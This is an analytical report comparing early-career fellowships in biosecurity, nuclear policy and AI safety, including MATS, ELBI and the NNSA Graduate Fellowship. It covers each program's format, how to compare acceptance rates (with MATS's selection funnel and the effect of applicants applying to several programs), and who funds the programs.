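# Early-career fellowships in biosecurity, nuclear policy and AI safety: selectivity, funding, outcomes and room for more applicants

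## What the fellowships are and what each gives a fellow

Biosecurity, nuclear policy and AI safety are small professional fields concerned with large-scale disasters. People in biosecurity try to prevent dangerous disease outbreaks, natural or deliberate, and prepare for those that happen anyway. Nuclear policy covers deterrence, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. AI safety covers research and policy meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Unlike medicine or law, none of these fields has a standard way in, and all of them rely in part on fellowships, which are fixed-length programs that admit a small class of people, usually early in their careers, and give them training, contacts or a temporary post.

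The AI safety programs have far more applicants than places. Pivotal, which runs one of them in London, typically accepts around 3 percent of applicants. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 class of MATS, the largest AI safety research fellowship covered below, and about 120 received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026). Some people have therefore asked whether biosecurity and nuclear policy fellowships could take the applicants whom AI safety programs turn away.

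The word "fellowship" covers very different arrangements, and comparing acceptance rates or costs without separating them is misleading. A network fellowship is a part-time program of workshops and contacts for people who keep their present job or degree. A placement fellowship is a full-time paid post in a host office or organization for a fixed period. A research-training fellowship is a full-time program, lasting weeks or months, in which a fellow does a research project under a mentor. Someone who needs an income cannot live on a network fellowship, and an official who cannot leave her job for three months would get little use from a research-training fellowship.

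### Network fellowships

The main network fellowship in biosecurity is the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative (ELBI), which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security launched in 2012 and now also calls the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship. According to the Center's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship*, the program lasts ten months and doesn't require relocation. Fellows attend a workshop in the Washington area, another abroad, and a research symposium with former fellows near Washington. The Center pays for travel, meals and lodging at all three and arranges some other networking events. In a typical month, a fellow has a networking event or nothing scheduled.

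Fellows mainly gain contacts. The workshops cover the history, policy and practice of biosecurity, but much of the program consists of introductions to senior figures in the field and to the rest of the class. The 25 fellows of 2026 include staff of the World Health Organization, the European Commission, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the UK Home Office, along with researchers from RAND, Cambridge and MIT. Most of them already hold the sort of post a newcomer would hope to reach. One works at GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, and the 2025 class had a member from the UK's AI Safety Institute, so the network extends slightly into AI safety.

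ELBI's class size has hardly changed. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists 28 to 31 fellows in every class from 2017 to 2025, with no class for 2020. The 2026 class is the smallest of the nine it lists. Over 300 people have taken part in the program.

In nuclear policy the closest equivalent is the Nuclear Scholars Initiative, run by the Project on Nuclear Issues (PONI). The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, founded PONI in 2003 to develop younger specialists. The schedule is tighter than ELBI's. According to CSIS's *Nuclear Scholars Initiative*, scholars come to CSIS for two days every month from February to July, twelve days in all. A typical session includes talks with senior experts, career seminars, debates, simulations and table-top exercises, in which participants play out a crisis around a table. The subjects include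 deterrence, military operations, arms control, disarmament and emerging technology.

During the six months, each Nuclear Scholar can also publish a short analytical piece on PONI's blog, and some present their research at a PONI conference. PONI can pay travel costs for selected scholars from outside Washington, a narrower commitment than ELBI's. The Scoville Fellowship's *Center for Strategic and International Studies*, a profile of CSIS for people who might work there, gives the number of Nuclear Scholars since 2003 as 294, about eleven times the size of the present class.

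CSIS's *Nuclear Scholars Initiative Class of 2026* lists 26 members, including a B-52 bomber crew commander, an Air Force missile officer in Wyoming, doctoral students, and several program managers at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. One scholar was serving as an NNSA Graduate Fellow at the time, two more had finished that fellowship, and another had been a Scoville Fellow. Both of those fellowships are placement programs, and a person can hold a placement and a network place at the same time. Adding up the alumni of all the nuclear fellowships would therefore count some people twice. Similarly, a member of ELBI's 2025 class worked in a Defense Department office as a Horizon Biosecurity Fellow.

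In 2026 PONI started a Congressional Fellowship, which admits only people who already work on congressional staffs, according to CSIS's *PONI Congressional Fellowship*. Over nine months, fellows attend three one-day workshops, a two-day visit to a national security site and a closing event, about six days altogether. One member of the first class handles defense for the House majority leader, according to CSIS's *PONI Congressional Fellowship Class of 2026*. CSIS also runs a Mid-Career Cadre, mainly for people with seven or more years in the nuclear field.

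### Placement fellowships

The NNSA Graduate Fellowship Program (NGFP) is the largest placement program in these fields. It began in 1995 with three fellows. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a Department of Energy laboratory, has administered it since 2002. PNNL reports that recent classes have had about 70 fellows and that the program has had more than 850 in total. The thirtieth class, for 2025–26, has 72 fellows (PNNL, 2026).

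Fellows serve for a year, from June to June, on a salary. They work on site at NNSA and Department of Energy offices, but they are PNNL employees rather than federal employees. Some go instead to partner agencies, such as the Department of Commerce, the Department of State or the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Fellows do the same kind of work as junior members of the host office and also attend training and professional events. PNNL describes two members of the 2025–26 class. A mechanical engineer in the Air Delivered Weapons Division in New Mexico helped to draft the formal work authorizations for maintaining the US deterrent. A graduate in international policy worked on nuclear export controls in Washington. Other fellows help to secure radioactive material abroad, plan the dismantlement of warheads or prepare for emergencies at nuclear sites. PNNL's *NNSA Graduate Fellowship Program*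 opened applications on August 1, 2026 for a class that will start in June 2027.

The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship places recent graduates full-time at nonprofit organizations in Washington for six to nine months. According to the fellowship's *Application Information*, 25 organizations participate. The fellow chooses one with help from the program's staff, board and alumni, looking for a match between her interests and the host's needs. She joins in the host's work, usually research, writing and organizing, but does not lobby Congress. She also gets meetings with policy experts, a small budget for conferences or courses, and two mentors, one a board member and the other a former fellow. Besides nuclear weapons, the fellowship covers peacebuilding, climate and security, emerging technology (including AI) and global health security (including biosecurity).

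Scoville classes are very small. The Scoville Fellowship's *Meet our Fellows* lists two people for spring 2026, three for each of the two terms of 2025 and four for fall 2024. A fellow placed at CSIS works for PONI and may help design table-top exercises for the Nuclear Scholars Initiative, a network fellowship for slightly more senior people. Scoville's organizers rule out applicants who want to pursue independent research in Washington, which is close to what MATS supports.

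The Nuclear Security Working Group (NSWG) places fellows in the offices of members of Congress. George Washington University administers the competition. According to *The NSWG Congressional Fellowship*, NSWG plans to place up to four fellows in 2026, split equally between Democratic and Republican offices, each working full-time from January to December. University faculty and NSWG experts choose finalists, and the congressional offices interview them and make the offers. Fellows work as members of the office staff. They typically brief the senator or representative before hearings and meetings, provide expertise on security questions, and answer letters from constituents.

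The program has been larger in the past. The Nuclear Security Working Group (NSWG) lists seven fellows for 2018, ten for 2019 and eight for 2020, some of them in a second year. TechCongress runs a similar program for technology policy, placing technologists in congressional offices. Its *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* include an engineer with machine-learning experience on the staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a cryptography specialist in Senator Ron Wyden's office. For an applicant who cares about AI governance and wants to work in government, TechCongress is a closer substitute for an NSWG place than any research fellowship.

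The Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows program fits the label less well. The Stanton Foundation, a charity, supports young scholars for twelve months of policy research at one of seven institutions. According to the foundation's *International and Nuclear Security*, these include RAND, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Council on Foreign Relations, MIT and Texas A&M. Scholars apply to the host, not the foundation. Like the NGFP, the program places people with a host for a fixed year, but Stanton fellows spend it on their own research. They can also go on to another fellowship, as one of the NSWG's 2018 fellows did right after a Stanton fellowship at RAND.

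### Research-training fellowships

MATS is the model for this kind of program in AI safety. It is an independent nonprofit that works mainly from Berkeley, California, with a second office in London. It began in late 2021, and its first full-scale class, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. That class spent five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced the program's largest class, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. That is nearly one mentor per fellow, up from about one for every four fellows in 2022.

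The core program lasts ten to twelve weeks and normally takes 40 hours a week. Each fellow works on a research project in a "stream," a small group with a shared research agenda and one or more mentors. Mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Security Institute and nonprofit groups. Streams organize the work differently. In the stream Anthropic leads, researchers pitch ideas in the opening days, and fellows have about a week to try some and state their preferences. From the second week, each fellow works on a project with the researcher who proposed it. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, most fellows work on several projects and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's work.

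The months after that are much alike. A fellow meets the mentor for at least an hour a week and exchanges messages between meetings. Most fellows also meet a research manager, a MATS employee who helps with planning and stalled projects. There are seminars and short weekly talks by fellows, and fellows socialize a good deal because MATS provides housing and meals as well as an office. MATS (2026), written for prospective applicants, lists two milestones in the twelve weeks. The first has usually been a written research plan, and the second is a poster at a closing symposium attended by members of the AI safety community.

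Most MATS fellows spend longer in the extension than in the twelve-week core program. At the end of the twelve weeks, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS says that about 75 percent continue into it. In one earlier class, it counted 75 of 98. MATS estimates that about 60 percent of all the time people spend in the program falls in the extension, which is consistent with three-quarters of a class staying for six months. A fellow who takes the longest extension spends about fifteen months at MATS, compared with twelve months at the NGFP.

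MATS says it is moving to three classes a year. The autumn 2026 class, part of that move, started on September 28, and MATS says the next will run from January 19 to April 10, 2027. The autumn program has a biosecurity track for the first time. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists projects on stockpiles of protective equipment, shelters against engineered pathogens, models of which pandemic defenses are worth their cost, and the use of AI for early detection. Supervision in this track follows the same pattern as in the rest of the program, though mentors' habits vary. One offers half an hour of strategic advice every Monday and Thursday and warns that this does not include debugging code.

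Pivotal runs a shorter fellowship with the same structure. Fellows work in person for nine weeks at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several AI safety groups share. They meet one to one with an outside mentor each week, and a Pivotal research manager helps them scope their project and plan their careers. Fellows usually produce a paper or a policy brief. Pivotal says a cohort has about 25 people. Before the summer 2026 cohort began, it counted 129 alumni from seven earlier cohorts, an average of 18 each, so recent cohorts are larger. Strong projects can continue for up to six months, and in the cohort before summer 2026, about 90 percent of fellows who applied for an extension got one.

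In 2026 Pivotal extended the format to biosecurity. Its first Frontier Biodefense Fellowship was scheduled for August 3 to October 2 in the same London office, with the same nine weeks and weekly meetings and an extension of up to two months. Pivotal planned for at least 20 fellows and did not require a background in biology. The projects concern what protects people once prevention has failed, such as detection systems, protective equipment and medical countermeasures. Five of the 17 mentors also appear on ELBI's class lists, the earliest from 2019 and one from the current class. The two fellowships serve different purposes despite this overlap, because ELBI's network fellowship supplemented the mentors' existing careers, while the Pivotal fellows they supervise are trying to start one.

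### Class size and time

Headcounts alone don't show how much each program provides. The 26 Nuclear Scholars of 2026 spend a combined 312 days in workshops, a little over one person's working year. The 72 NNSA Graduate Fellows of 2025–26 do 72 years of full-time work. The 120 MATS fellows of summer 2026 spend a combined 28 years or so in the core program. If three-quarters of them also take a six-month extension, as in earlier classes, the total rises to about 73 years, roughly equal to the NNSA total. This estimate excludes the year's other MATS classes and assumes that a much larger class will extend at the same rate as earlier ones, which can't be known yet.

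The main programs compare as follows.

| Program | Kind | Length | Time required | Latest class size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBI | Network | 10 months | Part-time: two workshops, a symposium and some events | 25 (2026) |
| Nuclear Scholars Initiative | Network | 6 months | Two days a month | 26 (2026) |
| NNSA Graduate Fellowship (NGFP) | Placement | 12 months | Full-time | 72 (2025–26) |
| Scoville Fellowship | Placement | 6 to 9 months | Full-time | 2 (spring 2026) |
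| NSWG Congressional Fellowship | Placement | 12 months | Full-time | Up to 4 (2026) |
| Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows | Placement, for research | 12 months | A year of research at the host | No figure given |
| MATS | Research-training | 10 to 12 weeks, then an optional 6 to 12 months | Full-time, 40 hours a week | 120 (summer 2026) |
| Pivotal Research Fellowship | Research-training | 9 weeks, then up to 6 months | Full-time, in person | About 25 (summer 2026) |
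| Pivotal Frontier Biodefense Fellowship | Research-training | 9 weeks, then up to 2 months | In person throughout | At least 20 planned (2026) |

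## How to compare their acceptance rates

An acceptance rate is the number of offers or places divided by the number of applicants, but programs count both differently. For example, one program counts everyone who submitted a first form, while another counts only those who finished a long application, and some publish a minimum such as "300+". The fairest common basis is offers divided by the number of people who submitted the first form, since most programs publish figures close to those. MATS's published counts of the people left at each stage of its summer 2026 selection show how much the choice matters.

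### The MATS funnel

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied. In the first stage they described their background, experience and motivation and picked the research tracks that interested them. A large language model (LLM) then rejected those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, leaving 1,991. In the second stage an LLM scored the applications against written criteria, and 804 people reached the third stage, where they applied to particular streams. Streams engaged with 519 people, usually through a work test or an interview, and ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waitlist.

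The offer rate is 5.7 percent among all applicants, 16 percent among those who reached the third stage, and 24 percent among those a stream engaged with. An applicant therefore learns very little from a rate published without its denominator.

The first LLM screen removed 212 people, about one in ten, while the second stage removed 1,187. MATS intended to take in more people than its mentors could review and use a score to shrink the pool. The LLM also advised each stream on whom to consider. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that streams almost never ranked people the LLM had advised them to reject, but ranked only about 3 percent of those it had advised them to advance. The LLM therefore worked well enough as a filter but was not much help in choosing fellows.

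The second-stage score mattered most for the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI systems and which three-quarters of applicants selected. MATS computed it as follows:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Before adding the component scores, MATS multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience matched the streams directly, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. Composites run from 0 to 4. An applicant who scored 3 on every component would have a composite of 3.0 with directly relevant experience and 2.4 with distant experience, slightly below the average of 2.46 among empirical applicants in the third stage. This adjustment could considerably lower the ranking of a capable biologist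 or physicist.

MATS says the second stage lets through roughly the top 600 on this score, but 804 people reached the third stage. Other routes explain much of the gap. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 133 people advanced because the LLM had recommended them to a particular stream, and 14 because they scored in the top tenth on CodeSignal, a standardized coding test. Streams later ranked five of those 14, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced by the ordinary route.

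A single acceptance rate also averages over people with very different chances. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* splits the 1,683 empirical applicants into fifths by composite score. Streams ranked 97 of the 338 people in the top fifth, or 29 percent, and about 22 of the 1,010 in the bottom three-fifths, or 2 percent. Part of that difference arises because people with low scores rarely reached a stream. Even among applicants who reached the third stage, a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the score had no predictive value.

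The rates also differ by track:

| Track chosen in stage 1 | Applied | Reached stage 3 | Ranked | Offers | Offers ÷ applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

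These rows overlap because applicants could tick several tracks, and they ticked about 1.6 on average. The offers column therefore adds up to 186, although MATS made only 126 offers. The 36 theory offers went to people who had expressed an interest in theory, and some of them may have joined an empirical stream. MATS writes that the compute track had higher pass-through rates than the empirical track at most stages, but the counts don't support this. About 25 percent of compute applicants reached the third stage, compared with 38 percent of empirical applicants. The middle columns are less reliable than the outer ones. Elsewhere in the same set of analyses, MATS counts 791 empirical applicants in the third stage instead of 638, because it includes anyone with a stream application on file.

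### Is MATS getting harder to enter?

MATS staff put the acceptance rate at 33 percent in summer 2022, the first time applications were open to everyone, and at 4.3 percent in summer 2025. The 2022 class had 31 fellows, so about 94 people must have applied. The 4.3 percent rate is based on all first-stage applicants, and staff put the rate at about 7 percent among those who completed every stage.

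MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,454 completed applications two classes before summer 2026, which would be summer 2025. Seven percent of that is about 100 places, and if those places went to 4.3 percent of first-stage applicants, there were about 2,300 people at that stage. In summer 2026 there were 2,203. On that basis, MATS became slightly easier to get into between the two summers, with the acceptance rate rising from 4.3 to 5.7 percent, because the number of places rose while the pool hardly changed.

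Someone who compared the 7 percent for 2025 with the 5.7 percent for 2026 would reach the opposite conclusion. That comparison is probably wrong. In 2026 people wrote applications to streams only after they had passed the first two stages, so "completing an application" took less work than it had the year before. MATS's counts of completed applications, which go from 1,296 to 2,210 between the last two classes, probably overstate the growth in interest for the same reason. (The 2,210 includes seven duplicates, which is why the funnel starts at 2,203.)

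### Biosecurity and nuclear policy

ELBI's applicant counts come from its class announcements. According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2022), the Center chose 30 fellows from 228 applicants after opening the program to nearly all countries. The 2023 class had 31 fellows from "more than 227" applicants. The pool may have stayed the same size, or the Center may have reused the 2022 figure. For the 2024 class, about 350 people applied for 30 places, which the Center called the largest pool in the program's history. The Center chose 31 fellows from "300+" applicants for the 2025 class and 25 from "270+" for the 2026 class.

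ELBI's rate has therefore fallen from about 13 percent to 9 or 10 percent. The drop between 2025 and 2026 comes from the smaller class, since the published minimum for the applicant pool also fell. Because the published applicant counts for the last two classes are minimums, the true rates may be a little lower. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Apply to the ELBI Fellowship*, applications for the 2027 class were to run from August 15 to September 30, 2026, and the Center will announce the class by the end of December, after which this comparison can be updated.

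The NGFP used to be much easier to get into than ELBI. PNNL's *National Nuclear Security Administration Graduate Fellowship Program Class of 2024–2025 Annual Report* gives 65 fellows from 333 applicants, an acceptance rate of almost 20 percent. The number of applicants had already grown 40 percent, from roughly 240 the year before. For the 2025–26 class, more than 650 people applied for 72 places, so the acceptance rate was at most 11 percent.

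For the 2024–25 class, the NNSA and its partner agencies chose about 200 candidates to interview, six in ten of those who applied, and held more than 500 interviews. The applicant pool doubled for the next class, but they held nearly 520 interviews, so an applicant that year probably had a much smaller chance of speaking to a host office.

The best available count for the Scoville Fellowship is from 2015. *New Scoville Peace Fellows to Address Middle East Security, Iran, CTBT* (2015), an announcement by Carnegie Corporation, a foundation that funds the fellowship, reports that three fellows were chosen from 208 applicants. That is 1.4 percent, lower than any rate MATS has reported. The number of applicants may have changed a great deal since then, but with two places, as in spring 2026, the rate would reach 10 percent only if 20 or fewer people applied. To calculate a rate for the Nuclear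 Scholars Initiative, a funder would have to ask CSIS how many people applied for its 26 places in 2026.

The table below puts offers or places over first-stage applicants wherever the figures allow it.

| Program and class | Applicants | Offers or places | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | About 94 (implied) | 31 | 33% |
| MATS, summer 2025 | About 2,300 (implied) | About 100 (implied) | 4.3% |
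| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| Pivotal, typical cohort | About 830 (implied) | About 25 | About 3% |
| ELBI, 2022 | 228 | 30 | 13% |
| ELBI, 2023 | More than 227 | 31 | Under 14% |
| ELBI, 2024 | About 350 | 30 | About 9% |
| ELBI, 2025 | 300+ | 31 | At most 10% |
| ELBI, 2026 | 270+ | 25 | At most 9% |
| NGFP, 2024–25 | 333 | 65 | 20% |
| NGFP, 2025–26 | More than 650 | 72 | At most 11% |
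| Scoville, 2015 | 208 | 3 | 1.4% |

On the latest figures, the acceptance rates of ELBI and the NGFP are about two to four times those of MATS and Pivotal. The difference is real, but much smaller than the one based on the older NGFP figure. The Scoville count is also a reason not to assume that nuclear policy fellowships are easier to get.

### Why the same rate can mean different things

Some of the remaining difference is unrelated to how good an applicant must be, partly because some applications take more effort than others. Pivotal recently shortened its application. The main form should now take most people under an hour, and each mentor's section another 15 to 30 minutes. Only shortlisted people go on to a video interview, a work task and a personal interview. Pivotal also pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it later accepts. Both measures should attract more applicants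 and so lower the published rate without changing who gets a place. Scoville requires transcripts, two references and a list of five or six organizations where the applicant would like to work, all at the start, so people who think they have little chance are less likely to apply.

Application time can also vary widely within AI safety. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag kept a record of seven applications to AI safety programs. MATS took 22 hours, 13 of them on questions for particular streams. ERA, another paid in-person fellowship, took three and a half hours from the first form to the final interview. Yeedrag had heard that MATS accepted 5 to 8 percent of applicants and that ERA made offers to about 1 percent. The rates are second-hand and the hours are one person's, but they fit the expected pattern of shorter applications attracting more people per place.

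Acceptance rates also depend on who may apply. The NGFP has a citizenship requirement, a minimum grade average of 3.0 and a rule that applicants must be in graduate school or have left it within the previous 18 months. Most people who don't meet these rules never apply, so they aren't counted in the denominator. Recruiting also affects who applies. For the 2024–25 class, PNNL's staff held 87 events with 71 partner universities, and 88 percent of the fellows came from partner universities. The big jump in applications came with the first class to include people who had only a bachelor's degree. PNNL doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of its recruiting, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in the acceptance rate from 20 to 11 percent came from the wider rules.

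The strength of the applicant pool matters at least as much. Streams ranked 147 of the 1,683 empirical applicants to MATS, or 8.7 percent. If the bottom three-fifths by composite score had not applied, streams would have lost only about 22 of those 147 candidates and would have ranked 19 percent of the remaining 673 applicants, which is close to the NGFP's older acceptance rate. ELBI's pool may be similarly strong, since most of its fellows already work in the field, but people outside the Center can't tell that from the number of applicants.

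For the same reason, a low acceptance rate is weak evidence of how good the admitted people are. *MATS fellow selection* reports that in the four MATS classes before summer 2026, completed applications varied between 878 and 1,454, while the average rating mentors gave their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. Mentors may rate fellows against their own expectations, which would keep the averages flat even if the quality of fellows changed. But application data also predicted those ratings only weakly, explaining between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in the three classes MATS tested. Higher scores on the coding test helped people get in but had almost no relation to how mentors rated them.

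### One person, several applications

Double counting is the distortion that matters most for the question of rejected applicants. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five full-time programs, and each program has 40 places. Every program reports an acceptance rate of 4 percent. But the programs have 200 places in total and nobody can take two, so if all the places fill, 20 percent of the applicants get one.

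The general rule is short. If every place fills and nobody holds two, then

chance of getting any place = average acceptance rate × average number of applications per person

where the average acceptance rate is total places divided by total applications. A program's own rate equals a person's overall chance only if everyone applies once.

The result is the same whether or not the programs want the same people, as long as they keep making offers until they are full. If they choose at random and independently, 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5 percent of people, get at least one offer in the first round. A few get more than one, and programs refill the places those people decline. If the programs all rank the applicants identically, the same 40 people get all 200 of the first offers but can accept only 40. The programs then have to make close to 1,000 offers in all to fill their 200 places. Each program's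 published rate could therefore be nearly 20 percent if it counts offers, or 4 percent if it counts people who turned up. If programs with identical rankings stop after the first round, 160 places stay empty and only 4 percent of the applicants get an offer.

Real programs fall somewhere between those cases, and the record of one blogger, yeedrag, suggests that their choices agree more than chance would predict. Yeedrag applied to seven programs and received offers from three: ERA, the Astra fellowship in Berkeley, and SPAR, an unpaid online program. MATS and MARS rejected yeedrag, who withdrew from the last round at another program after accepting Astra's offer, and one program had not yet decided. By yeedrag's account, SPAR accepted about 18 percent of applicants and ERA about 1 percent. If both chose at random at those rates, someone who applied to both would get into both about once in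 550 attempts. This is only one person's record, and people with three offers are more likely to write about them. Still, all seven programs counted the same person as an applicant, and ERA presumably had to offer that place to someone else.

Applying to several programs is also easy. Astra accepted the references and coding score that yeedrag had used for MATS, and much of the general MATS application could be reused for other programs. The seven applications took about 61 hours in total, more than a third of that on MATS.

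People also apply to the same program more than once. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26 percent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Streams ranked 15.2 percent of these returning applicants and 6.2 percent of first-timers. Much of the advantage came from getting through the early stages. Among empirical applicants in the third stage, streams ranked 25.9 percent of returning applicants and 14.6 percent of first-timers. MATS can't tell how much of the advantage is due to people improving, learning how to write the application, or not reapplying if they had been far from getting in. A person who applies to three classes in a row has a better chance of getting into at least one than the acceptance rate for any single class, and is counted three times if yearly applicant totals are added together.

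To correct for all this, programs would have to match their applicant lists and count distinct people. Without that, one can still set upper and lower limits on the share of applicants who could have had a place. MATS and Pivotal both ran full-time programs in summer 2026, with about 151 offers or places between them. Pivotal's usual acceptance rate implies that about 830 people applied to it. If all of them also applied to MATS, the two programs had 2,203 distinct applicants, and 6.9 percent could have had a place. If none did, there were about 3,000 applicants, and 5 percent could have had one. Including more programs widens the gap between the limits, because each adds places and an unknown number of new applicants.

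## Who pays and what a place costs

A fellowship's acceptance rate depends partly on how many places its funders will pay for. ELBI and MATS both get much of their money from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The nuclear fellowships rely on the US government, a handful of foundations, or funders their organizers don't name.

### ELBI's change of funder

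In announcing the 28 ELBI fellows for 2016, the UPMC Center for Health Security (2016), now part of Johns Hopkins, credited the program's founding in 2012 to support from the Defense Department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The department paid for the first five years and, as of 2016, was not planning to renew its funding.

Open Philanthropy took over funding of the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative from the Defense Department in October 2016, with a three-year grant of $2,744,000. According to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security — Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative*, the department's reasons for not continuing were unrelated to the program's quality, and future defense funding was uncertain. The grant was meant to fund a class of about 28 each year and more activities for the growing number of alumni.

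Open Philanthropy considered the lack of a pipeline of future leaders a significant gap in biosecurity, and gave three reasons why ELBI could help. First, ELBI offered young people with relevant training a way into a small field, and a shortage of experts was expected to limit how fast Open Philanthropy could expand that field. Second, ELBI connected specialists who rarely worked across subfields, although many of the hard problems need several kinds of expertise at once. Third, it could improve US government decisions, at first by bringing new ideas to agency staff and later by helping better-qualified people into senior posts.

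Open Philanthropy based the grant mostly on judgment. It cited ELBI's reputation in the field, its own favorable view of the Center, and the opinion of Jaime Yassif, its program officer for biosecurity, who had been an ELBI fellow in 2012. It disclosed that connection but gave no figures on what earlier fellows had gone on to do. Most of the 2026 class already work in biosecurity, so a funder who wanted to bring newcomers into the field would have to check whether ELBI still does that.

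Since then, larger grants to the Center have funded ELBI. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security — Biosecurity, Global Health Security* records $20,192,755 over three years from September 2019 for policy research, communications and advocacy as well as ELBI. That is about $6.7 million a year, more than seven times the yearly value of the 2016 grant. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended another $10 million over three years, or about $3.3 million a year, for the Center's biosecurity work. It doesn't publish ELBI's share of either grant, so outsiders can't calculate a current cost per fellow from them.

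In December 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security named Open Philanthropy as the program's supporter and mentioned no other. A three-year grant made in 2023 would run out in 2026, so the class of 2027 may depend on new money. Coefficient Giving is still funding the Center, though. It is paying for 2027 scholarships of $10,000 each for up to two doctoral students who research severe pandemics, according to the Center. Open Philanthropy had also made two smaller grants, of $381,220 and $86,981, for a Health Security Scholars program that funds early-career professionals.

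### MATS and the same funder

Open Philanthropy paid for MATS class by class. Its *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $2,381,609 in May 2024 for two classes, paid to another charity, AI Safety Support. *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records that a month later Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3,382,029 for the same two classes, this time to MATS itself, bringing the total to about $5.8 million.

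Separate grants funded the extension. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Open Philanthropy made many of its grants, granted $2,321,550 in March 2025 for the extensions of the winter 2024–25 class alone (*MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*). Including this money, the two classes received about $8.1 million.

MATS has looked for other donors too. In a fundraising post before the 2026 programs, Ryan Kidd wrote on MATS's behalf that Coefficient Giving funded MATS well but that MATS had large plans for growth. The plans included larger and more frequent classes, which MATS has since introduced, and a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers. He didn't say what share of the budget Coefficient Giving covered.

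### Who pays for the nuclear fellowships

NNSA pays for the NGFP, so the program's funding depends on what Congress gives NNSA each year. PNNL's published account of the program gives no budget, so the cost per fellow isn't public. The 2025–26 class was larger than the one before, and PNNL was taking applications again in August 2026, so the program has kept recruiting through the federal budget decisions of 2025 and 2026. That is weak evidence about its finances, because a program can keep recruiting while it cuts travel or training, or plans a smaller class.

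ELBI, Scoville, Stanton and MATS name only private funders. Federal cuts would affect them indirectly, for instance if an agency that employs an ELBI fellow stopped letting staff attend workshops. The Defense Department's 2016 decision on ELBI shows that a federal agency can drop a fellowship for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

The Stanton Foundation pays for its fellows at the institutions that host them. Its description of the program doesn't give the value of a fellowship. CSIS's *About the Project on Nuclear Issues* lists no funder for PONI. Scoville pays for a little of PONI's labor through the salaries of the fellows it places there.

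The Scoville Peace Fellowship has the widest set of backers. Its *Funders and Financials* lists Carnegie, Longview Philanthropy, the New-Land Foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Ploughshares and individual donors. It also links to the organization's tax filings for 2014 to 2024, which readers can use to calculate the full cost per fellow by dividing a year's spending by that year's number of fellows. Some backers pay for specific places. Ploughshares' *Our Grantees* describes its grant as support for placing one or two fellows at a nuclear-focused organization in Washington.

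One of those backers, Carnegie Corporation of New York, made what it calls "a final grant" to the fellowship in December 2025 (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship*). By its own figures, Carnegie had supported Scoville since 2009 with eight earlier grants totaling $3.4 million, and the last four were $450,000 each. The final grant is $320,000 over 24 months (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2025), so it should run out around the end of 2027.

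Scoville's two 2025 classes had six fellows in total. At the current salary of $4,283 a month, six fellows cost roughly $154,000 if they all stay six months and $231,000 if they all stay nine. Carnegie's 2023 grant came to $225,000 a year, enough to cover nearly all the salaries even if everyone stayed nine months. Its final grant comes to $160,000 a year, which covers them only if almost everyone leaves after six. From 2028 the other funders would have to pay all the salaries, or Scoville would have to shrink classes that already have only two to four people.

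Carnegie praises the program in its description of the grant but gives no reason for stopping. The foundation remains interested in training people for nuclear work. At the same meeting, its trustees approved $300,000 for Dartmouth College to teach the analysis of strategic forces and $400,000 for a program to bring nuclear policy and AI specialists closer together.

### A shrinking group of nuclear funders

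Carnegie's decision hurts Scoville more because few other foundations pay for nuclear policy work. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a former MacArthur Foundation official's count of foundations that made grants in international security, which fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation withdrew in the 2000s. Many organizations turned to governments instead, but government funding also declined. Persbo and Seyle call the result a funding crisis and blame it partly on how few new people and ideas were coming into the field.

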